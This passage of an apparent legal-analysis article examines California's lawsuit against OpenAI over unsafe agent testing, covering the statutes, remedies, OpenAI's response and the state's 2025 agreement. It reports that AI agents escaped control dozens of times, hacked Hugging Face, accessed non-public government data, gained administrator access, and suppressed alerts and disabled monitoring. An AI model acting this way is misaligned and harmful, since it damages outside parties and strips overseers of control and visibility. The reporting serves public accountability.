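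The other statute, section 3494 of the Civil Code, lets public officials ask a court to end a public nuisance, something such as pollution that harms a community or a considerable number of people at once. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. It also says that OpenAI interfered with Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organizations and services, Reuters reported.

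The nuisance claim looks harder to win than the unfair competition claim, because the state has to show harm or danger to many people and the best-known victim is a single company. The unfair competition claim can succeed on OpenAI's statements alone if the state shows they were likely to mislead.

### Orders and money

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law and to make its testing and development safe. Such an order could cover training runs and internal experiments, where the Safety and Security Committee's power is uncertain.

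The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that the state is also seeking damages, but the complaint's title does not mention them and the Unfair Competition Law does not provide for them.

The complaint asks for penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the legal maximum. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the Foundation and the company would each owe at most $200,000. If it counted a misleading statement as one violation for each of, say, ten million Californians who relied on OpenAI's products, each defendant would owe at most $25 billion. A judge can set a much lower amount and almost certainly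 would in the second case.

Profits are hard to calculate because one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. The state would have to connect the unsafe testing to income from other products, perhaps by arguing that OpenAI saved money or reached the market sooner.

Any money the Foundation paid would come out of the charitable assets that Bonta's office is supposed to protect. Naming the Foundation as a defendant still makes sense because it controls the company and could be subject to the same court order. Altman is not a named defendant. The complaint allows for up to 100 more defendants whom the state has not yet identified, so Bonta could add executives later if he found evidence against them.

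### What the state alleges

California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with its models. Removing safeguards can be necessary to find out what a model can do, so the stronger criticism is of the environment in which OpenAI ran the tests. The state says that the environment was flawed, that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, and that it "ignored or missed signs" of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack.

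In its complaint, the state also argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had warned about the risk of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, and accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. This may be the state's best allegation, because OpenAI has already conceded part of it. OpenAI wrote in its technical report on the attack that it had missed several warning signs, according to WSHU's *CT leaders demand answers from OpenAI over rogue AI agents* (2026). NPR reported that OpenAI also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. But the state still has to show exactly what OpenAI promised and that the promise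 applied to this kind of test.

According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The Vietnamese news site An ninh Thủ đô reported in *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* that the company had disclosed only 27, but other coverage of the lawsuit does not give that figure.

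Bonta's office described the Hugging Face attack as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). That seems to go further than OpenAI's admission, because an agent can escape control without attacking anybody. International Business Times UK notes that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. However, the complaint describes several other serious incidents, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June and an attack on OpenAI's infrastructure that gave agents administrator access.

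Some of the allegations concern OpenAI's ability to supervise its models after the summer. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state cites OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If the state is right, the monitoring OpenAI relied on to keep its research safe had a serious weakness.

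Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. The complaint says the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. NPR reported a further allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. Discouraging them would also affect the Safety and Security Committee, which depends on staff to report problems that managers overlook or play down.

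### OpenAI's answer

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" when all the major AI developers had identified the same problem. He told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what went wrong. He cited OpenAI's technical report, a separate independent report, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. The company had also notified the affected organizations. Pusateri said it would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office.

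The complaint about unequal treatment has some merit. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems gained unauthorized access to computer systems, and California had not sued either company over this when it sued OpenAI. But Bonta had said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, so OpenAI may only be the first company to be sued.

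As a legal defense, the argument could also hurt OpenAI. If every major developer knew that agents could escape, OpenAI would find it harder to claim that nobody could have expected this attack. It might do better to argue that its precautions were reasonable by the standards of the time, using other developers' practices as evidence.

OpenAI's claim of transparency is partly true. It published far more about the Hugging Face attack than the law clearly required, and Bonta's office learned the figure of 80 from the company. On 16 September OpenAI also promised to favor disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", Reuters reported. But a detailed account of one attack does not answer a request for details of the others. The court may have to compare the subpoenas with OpenAI's responses, since a company can answer a badly drafted question truthfully and still reveal little.

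### A lawsuit that does not rely on the 2025 agreement

Neither statute cited on the complaint's cover is about charities. The opening pages, which set out the state's case, don't mention the 2025 agreement, the Safety and Security Committee or the Foundation's charitable duties, and news coverage of the later pages describes no claim based on them. The agreement might still appear as background. The state might also be able to use a violation of charity law to support its case under the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law, but there is no public sign that it has done so.

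In the complaint, the state's lawyers refer to the Foundation and the company together as "OpenAI" and accuse both of running unsafe tests. The opening pages do not accuse the Foundation of failing to supervise the company. The lawyers therefore treat the nonprofit as part of the business, whereas Bonta had presented it in 2025 as a safeguard against the business. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the 2025 agreement for the state, is not among the eight lawyers listed under Bonta's name on the complaint.

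General law gives the state several advantages. It can sue the company directly, even though the agreement defines only the Foundation and the attorney general as parties. It does not have to prove that the Foundation's directors were disloyal or careless, or that the company disobeyed the committee. The court can also impose penalties, which the agreement does not provide for.

A claim under the agreement would have been harder to bring. The closest commitment is paragraph 12, the vague promise to keep reducing the risks that developing and deploying AI poses to teenagers and others. Hugging Face could count as one of the others, and testing is part of development, but OpenAI could point to dozens of safety measures it took in 2026.

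States that never had an agreement with OpenAI used similar laws. Alabama opened an investigation in August into whether OpenAI had broken the state's consumer protection law, according to Reuters' *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Florida asked a court for a temporary order barring OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Florida presumably did so in an existing case, since Reuters called California's lawsuit the first by a state over the cyberattacks.

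So the agreement gave California no obvious advantage in responding to the attack, which is a fair criticism but does not make it useless. Most of its terms concern who controls the company and what the committee may order. Nobody has shown publicly that the company defied the committee or that the Foundation gave up control, so Bonta may have had no clear breach to sue over.

The California Attorney General can still enforce his agreement with OpenAI after suing under other laws. The agreement does not affect his rights in other litigation (paragraph 23) and waives none of his rights (paragraph 28). Disputes over the agreement belong in the same San Francisco court as the lawsuit, so he could ask to add a claim under the agreement if the evidence supported one. A settlement is more likely than the lawsuit to limit him, because a company that agrees to pay usually wants the state to drop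 related claims too.

The EyesOnOpenAI coalition had already asked Bonta in spring 2026 to check whether the Foundation was keeping its commitments under the agreement and to commission an independent valuation of its assets, according to the Economic Security Project. The coalition also asked whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported. If it had, that could matter a great deal, because Bonta's promise not to oppose the recapitalization depended on complete information. As far as has been reported, the lawsuit does not address any of these requests.

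### What happened to the quarterly meetings?

In paragraph 18 of the agreement, OpenAI promises Bonta's office quarterly meetings with senior people from the company and timely information about its operations. The agreement had been in force for more than a year when he sued, long enough for four meetings. There seems to be no public account of whether they all took place or what OpenAI said at them.

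Information about the company's operations surely includes incidents in which it lost control of an agent during a test. If OpenAI knew of dozens of these incidents and refused to describe them, Bonta could reasonably argue that it had violated paragraph 18 as well as obstructed his subpoenas. OpenAI could reply that the paragraph requires it to provide only information suited to a meeting with an agreed agenda, not internal documents or a report on every incident.

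OpenAI could also say that it discovered many of the incidents late, during the review that followed the attack. That would be a good excuse for not mentioning them in the spring, but it would not explain why the state was still asking for details in November.

The agreement gives Bonta more leverage over a merger than over a safety incident. A merger has to wait until the Foundation has given him the important facts, but if OpenAI says little about a safety incident, it can keep testing and selling models while the state's lawyers ask again.

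The need for subpoenas suggests that Bonta's office did not learn enough from the meetings, though they may have helped its lawyers decide what to ask for. The word "recently" in the complaint also suggests that the office did not hear about most of the 80 losses of control as they happened. CalMatters reported that Bonta had promised in October 2025 to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI. For the incidents of 2026, he apparently had to rely on the company's later disclosures, outside researchers and his general powers to investigate.

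### Delaware's quieter year

Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had also promised to watch OpenAI closely. "I'll file a lawsuit if I have to file a lawsuit," she said in Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025). Her office planned to monitor the company every quarter, and she expected the safety expert on the Foundation's board to report any problems immediately.

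By early December 2026 Jennings appeared to have taken no public action over the attack on Hugging Face or the other incidents. In August, 15 states wrote to OpenAI telling it to preserve its records, protect employees who report harmful conduct, and stop the tests that had led to the attack until it could run them safely. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, lists the signatories, and neither Jennings nor Bonta is among them. Bonta sued three months later, so not signing is weak evidence that Jennings was doing nothing.

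Jennings may have been working in private. Connecticut said in September that it would join a multistate investigation of OpenAI, but WSHU's report does not name the other members. She was willing to act on AI safety elsewhere, and in October she joined 23 other states in seeking to protect children and private chatbot conversations in Character.AI's bankruptcy, according to WGMD's *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

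Still, California's lawsuit does not make up for Delaware's silence. Bonta is asking whether OpenAI tested its models safely and described the tests honestly, not whether the Foundation's directors supervised the company properly. Delaware law governs the directors' duties, and Jennings is in a good position to ask what they knew before the attack, what they required afterwards, and whether they would have learned of the danger sooner if more of them had been independent of the company.

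### The same two officials, and a case that has barely started

Both attorneys general won re-election on 3 November. Bonta had about 64% of the vote against Republican Michael Gates (NBC Palm Springs, *Rob Bonta Wins Attorney General Race; Raul Ruiz Reelected to Congress*, 2026). Jennings won a third four-year term, with a similar share in the election-night count (WHYY, *Kathy Jennings wins third term as Delaware attorney general*). The two people who negotiated the commitments will therefore probably decide for several more years whether to enforce them.

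Bonta sued 13 days after the election. The state's financial interest in the AI industry had been a good reason to doubt that it would ever sue OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued, and the company's public response to the lawsuit contained no such threat.

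No ruling on the state's claims seems to have become public by early December. A defendant in a California civil case ordinarily has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so OpenAI's first answer might not be due until mid-December or later. Bonta repeated in his newsletter of 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. Reports of the filing do not mention a request for an emergency order. Unless Bonta obtains one, OpenAI can keep testing its models under its own rules while the case continues.
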